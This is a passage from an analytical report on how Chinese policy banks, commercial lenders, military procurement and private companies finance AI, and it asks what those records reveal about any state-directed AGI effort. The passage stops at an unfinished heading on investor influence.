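China Development Bank supplied 365 billion yuan of the 2026 money. The bank's own account divides its projects into five groups and names a few recipients in each:

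| Field | Projects | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 38 | 780 million yuan for three data centres, 410 million for iFlytek's model platform |
| Digital economy | 260 | 2.8 billion for a chip plant in Wuhan, 1.25 billion for a display factory |
| Green development | 422 | 1.16 billion for a nuclear power station |
| Consumption | 93 | 2.8 billion for 47 elderly-care projects |
| Transport and other | 566 | 4.98 billion for one railway |

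AI accounts for less than 3% of the projects. The bank gives no separate amount for AI, but 38 AI projects of average size would have received about 10 billion yuan. These figures may understate the support for AI, because the Wuhan chip plant is counted under the digital economy.

The iFlytek investment is the closest of these to frontier AI because the company develops its own large language models. It is about $60 million, a twelfth of what the railway got, and the bank says it aims to get more people and businesses using the models. That fits a policy of spreading AI through the economy better than a race to build the most capable system.

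The other two policy banks spread their money in a similar way. 张 and 刘 (2026) report in *2026年8000亿元新型政策性金融工具完成投放* that the Agricultural Development Bank put nearly 200 billion yuan into almost 2,000 projects in fields such as AI, the digital economy, drones, consumption and green development. That averages about 100 million yuan per project, and 45% of the bank's clients under the scheme are at county level. The Export-Import Bank made the largest chip investment that any of the three has named, 9 billion yuan for a production base in Guangdong, but 杜 doesn't say what kind of chips the base will make.

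The instruments also have a purpose unrelated to technology. *China's Policy Banks Complete 800 Billion Yuan Financing Push* (Fan, 2026) describes them as part of an effort to support slowing infrastructure investment. A government that needs to speed up construction will look for projects it can start soon, and in 2026 many of those were data centres.

### Bank of China's trillion yuan

Bank of China made the best-known Chinese lending pledge, promising 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years. The plan covers building computing centres and includes insurance as well as finance, according to ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*. In its results for 2024, Bank of China said it was the first bank to publish an action plan for the AI industry, which suggests that it also wanted credit for following national policy.

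By the end of June 2025, about five months after the announcement, Bank of China had more than 400 billion yuan of credit outstanding to 2,300 AI companies. Its *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* reports about 82 billion yuan more in equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. Together, these came to nearly half of the bank's five-year target. The bank is unlikely to have found that many new borrowers in five months, so much of the total was probably existing business with companies it now counted as part of the AI industry.

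In October 2026 the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, gave a newer total of more than 660 billion yuan for over 5,200 companies, according to 金融界's *中国银行董事长葛海蛟：中行累计为20万家企业提供科技贷款支持* (2026). That equals two thirds of the promised money, about a third of the way through the period. But if both totals measure the same thing, support grew by only about 180 billion yuan in the 16 months between them, or around 135 billion a year, well short of the 200 billion a year that the promise implies.

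The average is about 127 million yuan ($19 million) per company. Some borrowers may have received far more, but the bank hasn't published a breakdown. The 660 billion yuan is 2.6% of Bank of China's total lending of 25 trillion yuan, a figure from 凤凰网's *中国银行前三季度归母净利润同比增长5.53%* (2026).

In May 2026 the Bank of China promised at least as much for biomedicine over 2026–2030 as the trillion yuan it pledged for AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). An analyst who took the AI pledge as a sign of a crash program would have to explain why the bank made an equally large one for medicine.

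In September 2026, the bank announced a more specific plan with partners including the three big telecoms operators. It promised at least 300 billion yuan for the computing industry by 2030 and support for at least 100 major AI computing centres, Yicai reported. Even if all 300 billion went to 100 centres, the average would be 3 billion yuan (about $450 million) each. A directed program would be more likely to spend the 300 billion on one or two centres. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 300 billion is part of the earlier trillion, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

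### How relending works

The central bank opened a relending facility for technology in April 2024. It doesn't lend to companies itself. The money reaches them in several steps:

1. Government departments screen projects and send lists of approved ones to the banks.
2. A bank decides whether to lend to a listed project and on what terms. If the borrower fails, the bank takes the loss.
3. The bank borrows from the central bank against the loan. It used to get 60% of the loan's value and can now get 100%.
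4. The bank pays the central bank 1.25% interest on this money, which it borrows for a year at a time.
5. For some loans, the finance ministry pays part of the borrower's interest.

The facility has grown quickly. Its quota started at 500 billion yuan, then rose by 300 billion in May 2025 and by another 400 billion in January 2026, to 1.2 trillion (Global Trade Alert, 2026). The central bank raised it to 1.4 trillion in September 2026. Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan* describes the January increase as a jump from 500 billion within the year, which omits the 2025 increase and makes the expansion look more sudden than it was.

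Jiemian also reports that the facility now covers 14 sectors, including AI, electronics, greenhouse-style farming and commercial facilities for consumers. Private small and medium-sized companies that spend heavily on research also qualify. A bank could therefore use its whole allocation without financing any AI.

The facility's quota has grown, but the maximum lending it can support has fallen by 30%. The central bank's monetary policy report for the third quarter of 2026 mentions the increase to 1.4 trillion yuan alongside a change in the share of each loan that the central bank funds, from 60% to 100%. Under the old rule, 1.2 trillion yuan of central bank money could back 2 trillion yuan of loans, while 1.4 trillion now backs 1.4 trillion. Banks do get more help with each loan.

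### What the discount is worth

The subsidy in relending is the interest discount, not the 1.4 trillion yuan quota. China's one-year benchmark loan rate was 3.0% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's loan prime rates remain unchanged* (2026), which is 1.75 percentage points above the relending rate. If banks used the whole quota, the saving would be:

1.4 trillion yuan × (3.0% − 1.25%) = 24.5 billion yuan a year

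That is about $3.7 billion. The same sum for the January quota of 1.2 trillion gives 21 billion yuan.

Both results are upper limits. Banks may not use the whole quota, and new company loans cost slightly less than the benchmark, at about 2.9% in October, as Xinhua reported. More importantly, banks don't normally pay 3% for their own funding. The central bank's overnight rate is also 1.25%, according to 金融界's *LPR连续18个月维持不变* (2026). A bank would pay somewhat more for one-year funding, but the difference would probably be far less than 1.75 points. The interest the state gives up may therefore be only a few billion yuan.

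The finance ministry pays separate interest subsidies out of the budget. Its subsidy on equipment loans rose from 1 to 1.5 percentage points in January 2026, so a company that borrows 100 million yuan at 3% pays 1.5 million a year in interest and the ministry pays the other 1.5 million. BOFIT's *Growth of China’s credit stock slowed last year* (2026) reports the same 1.5-point subsidy for small private firms, for up to two years. If every relending loan qualified, which is unlikely, the ministry would pay another 21 billion yuan a year. The two kinds of help together would then cost at most 45.5 billion yuan, about 3% of the headline figure.

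Bad loans could cost more than the discount. The state owns the large banks, so it would eventually bear much of their losses. If 2% of the 1.4 trillion yuan were never repaid, the loss would be 28 billion yuan.

Nobody publishes AI's share of the facility. If it were as high as a quarter, the maximum discount for AI would be about 6 billion yuan a year, an eighth of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. A discount of that size would be useful to the industry but far too small to pay for a race to AGI.

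Technology bonds can inflate estimates of state support in another way. Companies and financial institutions issued 1.8 trillion yuan of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). Investors expect that money back with interest, and most of them would otherwise have bought other bonds. Banks also issue technology bonds (Bank of China sold 20 billion yuan of them), so adding bonds to bank loans can count the same money twice. The state contributes mainly by reducing risk. Caixin Global's *PBOC Details Coordinated Policy Playbook to Steer Credit* (2026) describes a tool, backed by 200 billion yuan of relending, that shares the risk on bonds from technology and private companies.

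### Technology loans after the property slump

At the end of 2025, small and medium-sized technology firms owed Chinese banks 3.63 trillion yuan, 19.8% more than a year earlier. By September 2026 they owed 4.27 trillion, as 任 and 吴 (2026), in *三季度末我国科技型中小企业获贷率为51.1%*, report. The central bank also publishes figures for "high-tech" companies of all sizes:

| Loans, end of September 2026 | Trillion yuan | Change over a year |
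| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and medium-sized technology firms | 4.27 | +20.1% |
| High-tech firms | 22.09 | +17.2% |
| Property | 50.08 | −5.2% |
| All yuan loans | 283.44 | +4.8% |

The first two rows may overlap, because a small company can also count as high-tech. Technology lending is growing much faster than overall lending, and government policy is one reason. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard in March 2026, a Shanghai loan officer called such lending "a political mandate" that affects how banks assess their managers.

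Banks are also lending more to high-tech firms because they have lost their best customers. Property loans fell by about 2.7 trillion yuan in the year to September, while loans to high-tech firms rose by about 3.2 trillion. Household loans fell by 2.0%, according to Xinhua. An economist quoted by 金融界 says banks face a shortage of good assets to lend against, and their average interest margin is down to about 1.41%. Xiaoxi Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told Reuters that the shift to technology results from both the property slump and policy.

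Lending is growing quickly in many fields outside property, as would be expected if banks mainly needed new borrowers. The central bank's broadest category, "technology loans", grew by 12.0% in the year to September 2026, compared with 13.0% for green loans, 15.7% for loans to the digital economy and 16.2% for loans to the elderly-care industry. Growth in technology loans has not sped up either, since MNI reports 12.5% for the year to June 2025. The 20% growth in loans to small technology firms does stand out, but regulators set banks targets for this kind of lending, and the loans are small, averaging about 14 million yuan ($2 million) for each of the 307,300 borrowers.

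The labels are also too broad to reveal much about AI. 金融界's *中行刘承钢：为20余万家企业提供科技贷款支持* (2026) reports that technology loans make up more than a third of Bank of China's corporate lending and go to over 200,000 companies. Growth in such a category is therefore very weak evidence of an AGI program.

### Loans that would point to AGI

Banks are reluctant to lend to companies that might build AGI. Guo Tianyong, a banking scholar and policy adviser interviewed by MNI, says banks favour borrowers with collateral and steady cash flow, which young technology companies mostly lack. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Reuters that these companies' collateral is often intellectual property, which banks find hard to value. A chip factory has machines that a bank can seize and a data centre may have tenants under contract, but a laboratory that spends its money on training runs leaves a bank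 little to recover if the research fails.

A very large loan to such a laboratory would therefore be strong evidence that somebody had told the bank to make it. The evidence would be stronger if the loan were unsecured, ran for ten years or more, charged no more than the benchmark rate and came from a policy bank. It would also be strong evidence if several state banks jointly financed one giant cluster for one user. Chinese policy banks have financed very large single projects before, so the lack of any known loan like this counts slightly against a directed program.

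The absence of visible AGI lending is only slight evidence against a state priority, because the published loan categories would not reveal such lending. A secret loan of 50 billion yuan, as much as DeepSeek's whole funding round, would add about 0.2% to total lending to high-tech firms, which is growing by 17% a year. Analysts need records of individual loans. Listed companies disclose some of these in their accounts, often with the term and collateral, but private laboratories and policy banks disclose much less. The project lists that ministries send to banks would be more useful than any relending quota, because they would show whether officials had put one laboratory ahead of thousands of factories and farms.

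The borrower's identity matters as much as the loan's terms. China Mobile could probably borrow tens of billions of yuan without collateral because of its ordinary phone business, and the loan would look unremarkable. If it spent the money on a cluster for a single laboratory, the bank's records might show only a loan to a telecoms company. The cluster would be easier to find through the contracts for its chips and servers.

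## Government and military procurement records

Chinese public bodies usually publish a notice when they want to buy something. In October 2026 the anti-smuggling bureau of Haikou customs, in the southern province of Hainan, invited bids to improve network security at its branch offices. The bureau would pay at most 263,610 yuan ($37,000), and the winner would have 20 days from signing the contract to install and test the equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Public Sector Hardens Cybersecurity Networks* (2026).

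Analysts like these records because they give details that budgets and fund totals rarely do. The notice, though for a purchase unrelated to AI, identifies the buyer, the item, the maximum price and the deadline. Once the buyer has chosen a supplier, a second notice names the winner and often gives the price.

### Budgets, tenders and awards

A budget lets an agency spend money on a broad category. A tender shows that the agency wants a particular thing, though it may never get it. An award shows that the agency has chosen a supplier, but doesn't prove that the supplier delivered anything or that what it delivered worked.

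Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for CSET, sorted 66,207 notices that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020:

| Type of notice | What it shows | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | A gap the buyer wants to fill | 5,620 |
| Inquiry | A request to suppliers for information or prices | 12,931 |
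| Bid solicitation | An invitation to compete for a contract | 10,691 |
| Competitive award | The winner among several bidders | 17,239 |
| Sole-source award | A supplier chosen without competition | 3,847 |
| Change or cancellation | A revised or abandoned purchase | 2,845 |
| Other | Various | 13,034 |

One purchase can produce several of these notices, so adding requests to awards would count it more than once.

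Public procurement records omit the details of many purchases. China's Government Procurement Law does not apply to purchases that involve state secrets, and it leaves military purchases to separate rules set by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In the 2020 sample, 21% of the notices were marked confidential and another 3% secret, and outsiders can learn little from these except that they exist. None were marked top secret, China's highest classification, so the most sensitive purchases probably leave no notice at all.

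### Military AI purchases in 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public equipment awards for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 contracts. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the public awards.

About a third of the 343 contracts were for autonomous vehicles, mostly drones. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The contracts went to 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010. The 205 contracts with a published price averaged $240,000 and ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data.

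The study is best known for its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It started from China's official defence budget of $209 billion, of which about 41% went on equipment, and applied AI's share of the contracts:

$209 billion × 41% × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

The true figure could be lower than this estimate, which Fedasiuk and colleagues call a floor because secret projects and research would add to it. The calculation applies AI's share of the *number* of contracts to a budget that also buys warships and fighter aircraft, so it could overstate AI spending if AI contracts are smaller than average. At the average published price, all 343 contracts would have cost about $82 million over eight months, or some $120 million a year, which is a thirteenth of the estimate. The estimate also depends on which buyers are included. Among the PLA's five main service branches,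 about one public contract in 20 involved AI, and using that share would raise the estimate to more than $4 billion.

The kinds of AI the PLA bought are also weak evidence of how much China prioritizes AGI. A separate CSET study of the same months found that the American and Chinese militaries gave similar attention to similar applications. Both bought many small systems from many small suppliers, which a modern military would probably do whatever its government thought about AGI.

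### Award notices from 2023 and 2024

CSET returned to the subject after the arrival of large language models. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They classified each notice twice, with a long list of keywords and with an OpenAI language model, and a person resolved any disagreements. Their broad definition of AI included virtual reality, data collection and hardware that "may incorporate" AI, but excluded medical systems.

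Of these notices, 2,090 listed a price, for a total of $535.5 million. The average was about $256,000, hardly more than in 2020. State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership.

| Type of supplier with at least two contracts | Contracts won | Known value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million |
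| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million |
| State-owned companies | Not given here | $242.9 million |

Based on the averages, state-owned companies won roughly 410 contracts, about a quarter of the total, but received well over half of the known spending.

The contracts were spread across 1,560 organisations, with the top 25 winning 23% of them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and China Electronics Technology Group, the most successful state-owned company, won 90. The most successful company without declared state ownership was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which won 20 for work such as speech translation. Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 defence AI contracts in the two years, for work that included tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones, according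 to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

Military buying of AI grew moderately. The PLA published 1,039 AI awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% (the study gives 16%). Their known value rose by only 12.5%, so the average award shrank slightly. If the PLA had been moving from experiments to a few very large projects, and publishing those awards, the average should have risen.

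### What military units ask for

Requests contain more technical detail than awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance, communications and cyber operations. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Another wanted over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses for a security system. Others asked for software to make deepfakes, detect submarines or spot early signs of an epidemic online.

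Most of the budgets were small, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues interpret these deadlines as a sign of prototyping, where the buyer wants to find out quickly what works. Ordinary purchases also often have short deadlines, such as the 20 days in Haikou, so short deadlines don't necessarily indicate the urgency of a crash program.

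Language models became prominent in procurement records in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several such requests. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that used DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack". Another wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths.

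A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China gives more examples. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, and explored using these and other Chinese models on isolated networks to write software.

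DeepSeek may receive no money from a procurement notice that names it. Anyone can download its models, so military units mostly pay other companies for servers and for integrating the models into their systems. One of the biggest winners of these contracts, 100 Trust, is a private hardware company from Shanxi province. The contracts are therefore evidence that the military is adopting frontier models, but they do little to fund the development of new ones.

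### Civilian buyers

Civilian purchases matter more for AGI than most military ones, because a state program could run through a university, a state laboratory or a telecoms company. Small civilian notices resemble the military ones. In the same month as the Haikou tender, North University of China in Shanxi offered 900,000 yuan ($126,000) for an assessment of its computer security. Police forces are adopting DeepSeek as well, though the Jamestown Foundation reports that they use it mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

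State-owned telecoms operators place much larger orders. In 2024 China Mobile invited bids for almost 8,000 AI servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 64,000 chips, enough for serious model training. But the company rents computing power to many customers, and a server tender doesn't show who will use the machines. Longgang district's server tender in Shenzhen didn't show this either.

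A tender is more informative if it specifies how the servers connect. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the buyer needs very fast links between them, preferably at one site. A buyer that mainly runs finished models for customers can spread its servers over many cities. A tender for tens of thousands of chips with very fast links at one site, reserved for one laboratory, would be strong evidence of concentrated support for frontier AI.

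### Frontier training in the military records

None of the CSET studies counts contracts for frontier training separately, but the published totals are too small to include much spending on it. All the AI awards from 2023 and 2024 with a stated value add up to about 7% of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. If the awards without a stated value were of average size, the share would be about 10%.

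The requests for computing power are small too. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with help from DeepSeek and Qwen models. In July 2024 another unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, about what 1,100 processor cores provide in a year. Both requests were for research tools. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but these came from separate units and were not for a single cluster.

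McFaul and colleagues included "general intelligence" and "strong AI" in their search of the award notices, so an openly labelled AGI contract should have turned up. They don't mention one in their main findings. This is only weak evidence against a directed program, because nobody running a secret program would label a public contract that way.

The PLA's use of commercial models is somewhat better evidence. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, China's leading commercial laboratories build the country's most capable models, not the government. If a state laboratory had a much better model, some military units would presumably use it instead of adapting DeepSeek. The government might still keep such a model from ordinary units, so this evidence makes a secret state laboratory less likely but doesn't rule one out.

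### Why the open notices are a biased sample

The PLA publishes AI requests largely to reach companies that don't already work for it. Established suppliers can get work through invitation-only or sole-source contracts, and McFaul and colleagues note that winning a public bid can lead to such contracts. Public notices therefore overrepresent small experiments by newcomers. More notices could mean that the PLA is buying more AI, or only that it is buying a larger share of its AI through public bids.

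An AGI effort might leave no trace in procurement records, even though some of the published requests are surprisingly sensitive, covering cyberattacks and operations against satellites. The PLA advertises for cyber tools because many companies might be able to supply them, but only a handful of Chinese companies can train a frontier model, and officials could visit those directly. According to ChinaTechNews, the House report describes several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading model developer, by people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit. No tender would record such a meeting, and what the visitors discussed is unknown.

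Nobody outside China knows what share of the PLA's procurement notices these samples cover. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the PLA's procurement platform publishes around 25,000 notices a day, while CSET's 2020 collection averages about 270. Datenna, a company that sells data on China, has more than 850,000 records since 2020, or about five weeks of notices at Jamestown's rate. The platform figure may include many duplicates and updates, or the collections may be missing most of what the PLA publishes. Percentages such as the 1.9% for 2020 are therefore more reliable for the sample than for PLA procurement as a whole.

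The counts also depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Datenna found 1,617 tenders since 2020 by searching for two Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence", while CSET's broader method found more than 9,000 requests in two years. The difference between these counts, or between CSET's 2020 figures and its later ones, would mostly reflect search methods rather than military spending.

Within these limits, procurement records are much better evidence of what a buyer intends to do with AI than the size of a fund. They show a military trying out AI in hundreds of narrow tasks. We would expect this under all three hypotheses, so it should barely change the odds between them.

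### When notices disappear

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are "no longer accessible online". CSET also withholds references to the individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check its reading of them.

Missing records can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. His suspicion was justified because fission papers had been common, and physicists had an obvious reason to keep publishing them unless someone had asked them to stop.

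The missing Chinese requests are much weaker evidence. They covered everything from cameras to deepfakes, so their disappearance doesn't point to any one project. Websites routinely remove old tenders, and Chinese officials also have a reason to hide them, since foreign researchers use them to identify companies that Washington could sanction. The PLA also kept publishing new requests, some of which CSET was citing in April 2026. Gaps can also arise on the researchers' side. CSET's award data lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023, and the study doesn't attribute this to secrecy.

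As with local bond records, a selective disappearance would be more telling than a general one, for example if notices for large AI clusters vanished while those for cameras stayed up. Military records offer little evidence of this kind because the PLA never openly advertised frontier training. The telecoms operators' tenders are more useful. If China Mobile stopped publishing its AI server tenders while its spending on servers kept rising, analysts would have good reason to ask who was using the machines.

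## Company spending and the financing of leading AI labs

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, and they buy the computers for them mainly with profits, loans and money from shareholders. State budgets and procurement notices don't show most of this spending. Between July and September 2026, the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop large language models, together recorded 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) of capital expenditure. The National AI fund has less than half that amount for its 13-year life.

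### What capital expenditure covers

Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets. Tencent's results filing defines it as mainly computer equipment and software, data centres, land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property other than media content. It therefore includes new offices but not researchers' salaries, which fall under research and development. Tencent spent 32.4 billion yuan on research and development in the quarter, up 42%, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

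Capital expenditure also mostly excludes rented computing. A company that rents servers for a few months records the rent as a running cost, and the servers' owner records the purchase. This matters most for computing abroad, which Chinese companies both rent and build. If Tencent builds a data centre in another country, the cost goes into the same total as its sites in China. Capital expenditure can therefore understate how much computing a laboratory has and overstate how much a company is building in China.

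A company's payments in a quarter also don't always match the spending it records. Tencent's capital expenditure for July to September was 81.4 billion yuan, but it paid out 65.1 billion for capital items, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. 智东西 calculates that it also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing. If the two payments don't overlap, Tencent paid out around 151 billion yuan in three months, nearly twice its reported capital expenditure. Its shift from 58 billion yuan of net cash in June to 14 billion of net debt in September is consistent with an outflow on roughly that scale.

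### What the companies spent in 2026

| Company | July–September 2026 | Other figures | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan | 67.8 billion in April–June | Company results |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | 166.2 billion over nine months | Company results |
| ByteDance | Unlisted | Up to $70 billion (470 billion yuan) under discussion for 2026 | Press estimate |
| Baidu | No figure | Operating cash flow of 2.8 billion yuan in July–September | Company results |
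| China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | No figure | Part of a 490 billion yuan forecast for 2025 that includes the internet companies | Academic forecast |

Tencent's quarterly capital expenditure was more than six times as high as a year earlier, but spending in the 2025 quarter was unusually low. Over nine months, capital expenditure rose by 179%. Higher prices also account for some of the increase. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices are high and will stay high in 2027, and Alibaba gave more expensive chip components as one reason for its own increase.

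Alibaba has promised more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and it recorded nearly a third of that amount in two quarters. The spending is straining its finances. Its profit fell by 76% in the June quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In the September quarter, 34.5 billion yuan more flowed out of the company than came in, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

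ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the biggest spender, but it publishes no accounts. In May 2026 it raised its planned spending for the year by at least 25% (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). By August it was considering spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027. The August figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed in 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Spending of $70 billion would be more than the central government's entire science budget.

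Baidu seems to be in less of a hurry. 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) reports that the company has 277 billion yuan in cash and investments, but doesn't give its capital expenditure. Baidu is buying back shares and expects to announce its first dividend by the end of the year. A company that put AGI ahead of everything else would spend that money on AGI instead.

The telecoms operators matter more to the state's share because the state owns them. The 490 billion yuan forecast, which China Banking News attributes to researchers at Renmin University, doesn't separate the operators' AI spending from that of the private companies. The operators' total capital expenditure would be a poor substitute because it also pays for phone and broadband networks.

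American companies are spending far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If Alibaba and Tencent kept up their average for the last two quarters for a full year and ByteDance spent the whole $70 billion, the three would spend about $145 billion, a fifth of the American total. The comparison is rough because all these companies also buy warehouses, offices or computers that have little to do with frontier models.

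### Who pays for the computers

The cloud business gives these companies an ordinary reason to buy computers. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the year to September, and carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies were among those buying more. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI computing to earn back its cost within three years. Lau says Tencent's new infrastructure is mainly for launching AI products, although it can also train later models. Neither company says how much of its computing goes to training.

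Commercial investors provide much of the outside money. In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan) of new shares to pay for AI, mainly infrastructure. That is more than the National AI fund's total capital.

ByteDance sought a $20 billion loan on the international market and took $29.6 billion because banks offered so much, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, coordinated the three-year loan, which can be extended to five years. The interest rate starts 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, among the lowest that any Chinese technology company has paid on such a loan. The banks were still settling their shares in early September, and some of the lenders may be Chinese state banks, as in ByteDance's previous offshore loan. But ByteDance can borrow cheaply because it is very profitable. It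 earned $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

A small laboratory without such profits has to sell shares, and the buyers sometimes include the state.

### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek's 51-billion-yuan round in June 2026 included 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, 10 billion from Tencent, about 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and smaller sums from the internet companies NetEase and JD.com. At an online meeting in May, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had no interest in anything that didn't make its models more intelligent, according to a source cited by Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

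Nearly all the outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that this partnership held 8.52% of DeepSeek after the round. Its investors share in any profit but have no votes in the company. The National AI fund is the only outside investor that holds its stake, 0.28%, directly. It is apparently also the only one with votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

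The AI fund seems to have paid about the same price for its shares as the other outside investors. Its investment and the roughly 30 billion yuan that the others paid for 8.52% both imply a valuation of about 350 billion yuan for DeepSeek, though Jiang's source put the valuation at about 400 billion. The state could have paid more to subsidise DeepSeek, or used its power over the company to demand a discount.

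### The second round

Four months later DeepSeek raised twice as much. It first sought 50 billion yuan but raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion), according to press reports. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes the state investors in this round as some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says they supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities. Each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

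Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, with about 10 billion yuan each. The smartphone maker Vivo, the carmaker Geely and the delivery company Meituan also invested. DeepSeek reportedly doubled its fundraising target because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst, both ordinary reasons for a company to raise money.

The company register doesn't give the size of DeepSeek's funding round, which was reportedly 105.5 billion yuan. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that 31 new partners joined a second partnership, whose registered contributions rose to 3.4 billion yuan. An analyst who took this for the amount raised would underestimate the round by a factor of about thirty. The partnership's registered stake of 17.3% does roughly match the reported figures, since 105.5 billion yuan would buy 17.1% of DeepSeek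 at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion.

### Working out the stakes

Press reports often give an investor's share of the partnership, which sounds much larger than its share of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Its share of the company is therefore:

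7.7% × 17.3% ≈ 1.3%

DeepSeek issued new shares in the second round, which raised its registered capital from 16.45 to 19.92 million yuan. Every existing stake, including those of the first-round investors, shrank to 83% of its former size. The AI fund's stake fell from 0.28% to about 0.23%, unless it bought more shares.

| Investor | How it holds its stake | Approximate share of DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
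| Tencent | Both partnerships | 4.0% |
| CATL and related funds | Both partnerships | 2.8% |
| China Mobile | Second partnership | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities entity | Second partnership | 1.3% |
| National AI fund | Directly | 0.23% |
| All identified state investors | Second partnership and directly | 4.9% |

DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the second partnership's stake. The difference is about 0.16% of the company, worth around 1 billion yuan at the new price. Any existing shareholder could have bought it. If the AI fund did, its direct stake would be about 0.4%.

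Across both rounds, state investors supplied roughly 29 billion of 157 billion yuan, or 19%. That is far below the state's share of China's private-equity market as a whole, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the market figure covers money promised to funds. The 27% figure for the second round probably leaves out some state money. SMIC and the memory-chip maker CXMT each invested 1 to 3 billion yuan. 杨 lists them separately from the state investors, although the Big Fund owns part of both. Counting them in full would raise the state's share of the second round to at most a third. Counting state money in the venture funds that joined would raise it further.

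### Whether small stakes carry influence

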